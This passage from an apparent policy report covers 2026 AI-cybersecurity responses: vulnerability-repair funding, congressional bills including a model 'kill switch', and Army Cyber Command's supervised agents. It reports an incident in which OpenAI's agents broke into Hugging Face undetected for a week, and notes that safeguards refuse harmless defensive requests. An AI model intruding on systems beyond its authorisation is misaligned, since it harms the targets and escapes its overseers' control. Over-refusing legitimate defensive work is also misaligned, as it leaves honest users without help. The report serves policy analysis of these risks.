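These controls also block honest users. Defensive and offensive requests can look identical, and Anthropic blocks many that are probably harmless to miss fewer dangerous ones. Hugging Face's investigators ran into this problem when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on their own company. Verifying who holds an account can help, because verified defenders can be allowed to do more, but it can fail when an attacker uses stolen access keys. It also doesn't cover people who run open-weight models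 on their own computers, since they don't need an account.

### Money for repairs

The June order responds to the backlog of unrepaired flaws with a clearinghouse led by the Treasury. Companies and infrastructure operators can volunteer to work with it. The clearinghouse would coordinate searches so they don't interfere with each other, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which repairs are most urgent. This could save maintainers from sorting through several reports of the same bug.

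The order's funding provision is weaker. It tells officials to look for existing grants that could support people developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". Better detection will add to the backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities unless somebody also pays to fix them. CSIS wants Congress to fund the organisations least able to pay, including open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities.

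Money can't solve the whole problem. A volunteer may not want to turn a hobby into a job, and a hospital may be unable to update a machine whose manufacturer has stopped supporting it. Still, paying for repairs has an advantage over limiting access to models, because no attacker can exploit a repaired flaw, whichever model they use.

### Proposals in Congress

Lawmakers' interest grew after the summer's incidents. Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) described a proposal from Representative Ted Lieu and others to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. This power would have helped little at Hugging Face, because OpenAI took a week to realise that the intruders were its own agents. It would also do nothing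 about copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

In September, LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reported that senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill. By early December three more ambitious proposals were on the table. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

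- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, is the least prescriptive of the three.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

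A law of this kind would remove a company's right to decline testing, and could provide the clear process that was missing in June. It would not solve the measurement problem that GAO and the National Academies identified, because a regulator with the power to block a model would still need a good way to tell which models are dangerous.

The White House is acting without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

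### The Army's own agents

US Army Cyber Command is putting agents to work while another part of the government tries to limit their risks. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that in April the command set up Task Force Lexington, with nearly a dozen military and civilian staff, to build agents that do the jobs of its human specialists. The first roles included data engineers and exploitation analysts. By October the task force had planned a Cyber Protection Team made up entirely of agents.

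Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, says the agents train and operate in a sandbox before working in the Army's part of the Defense Department's network. People check each agent's work and retrain the agent before it moves to the next task. The Army also has a separate programme, Project Griffin, to buy a set of agents that can defend its networks. The project received more than 100 submissions from industry and had narrowed them to two by October.

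Army officials argue that adversaries already use this technology and that the Army needs it too. This is a strong argument for defensive agents, since human analysts may be too slow to stop an intrusion that agents carry out in hours. But in May the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had joined other agencies in advising organisations to limit agents to low-risk tasks for now. Even closely supervised work inside a military network is hard to describe as low-risk.

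Eubank says the command treats each agent "just like a human operator" and bases the agents' limits on what people have learned about running, defending and attacking networks. He plans to relax those limits gradually as the agents improve. The NSA and its partners warn, however, that rules designed for people do not always work for agents.

Eubank said none of the agents had "strayed to this point". They had worked for about six months in narrow roles under tight supervision, so their record provides little evidence of how they will behave once the Army gives them more freedom.
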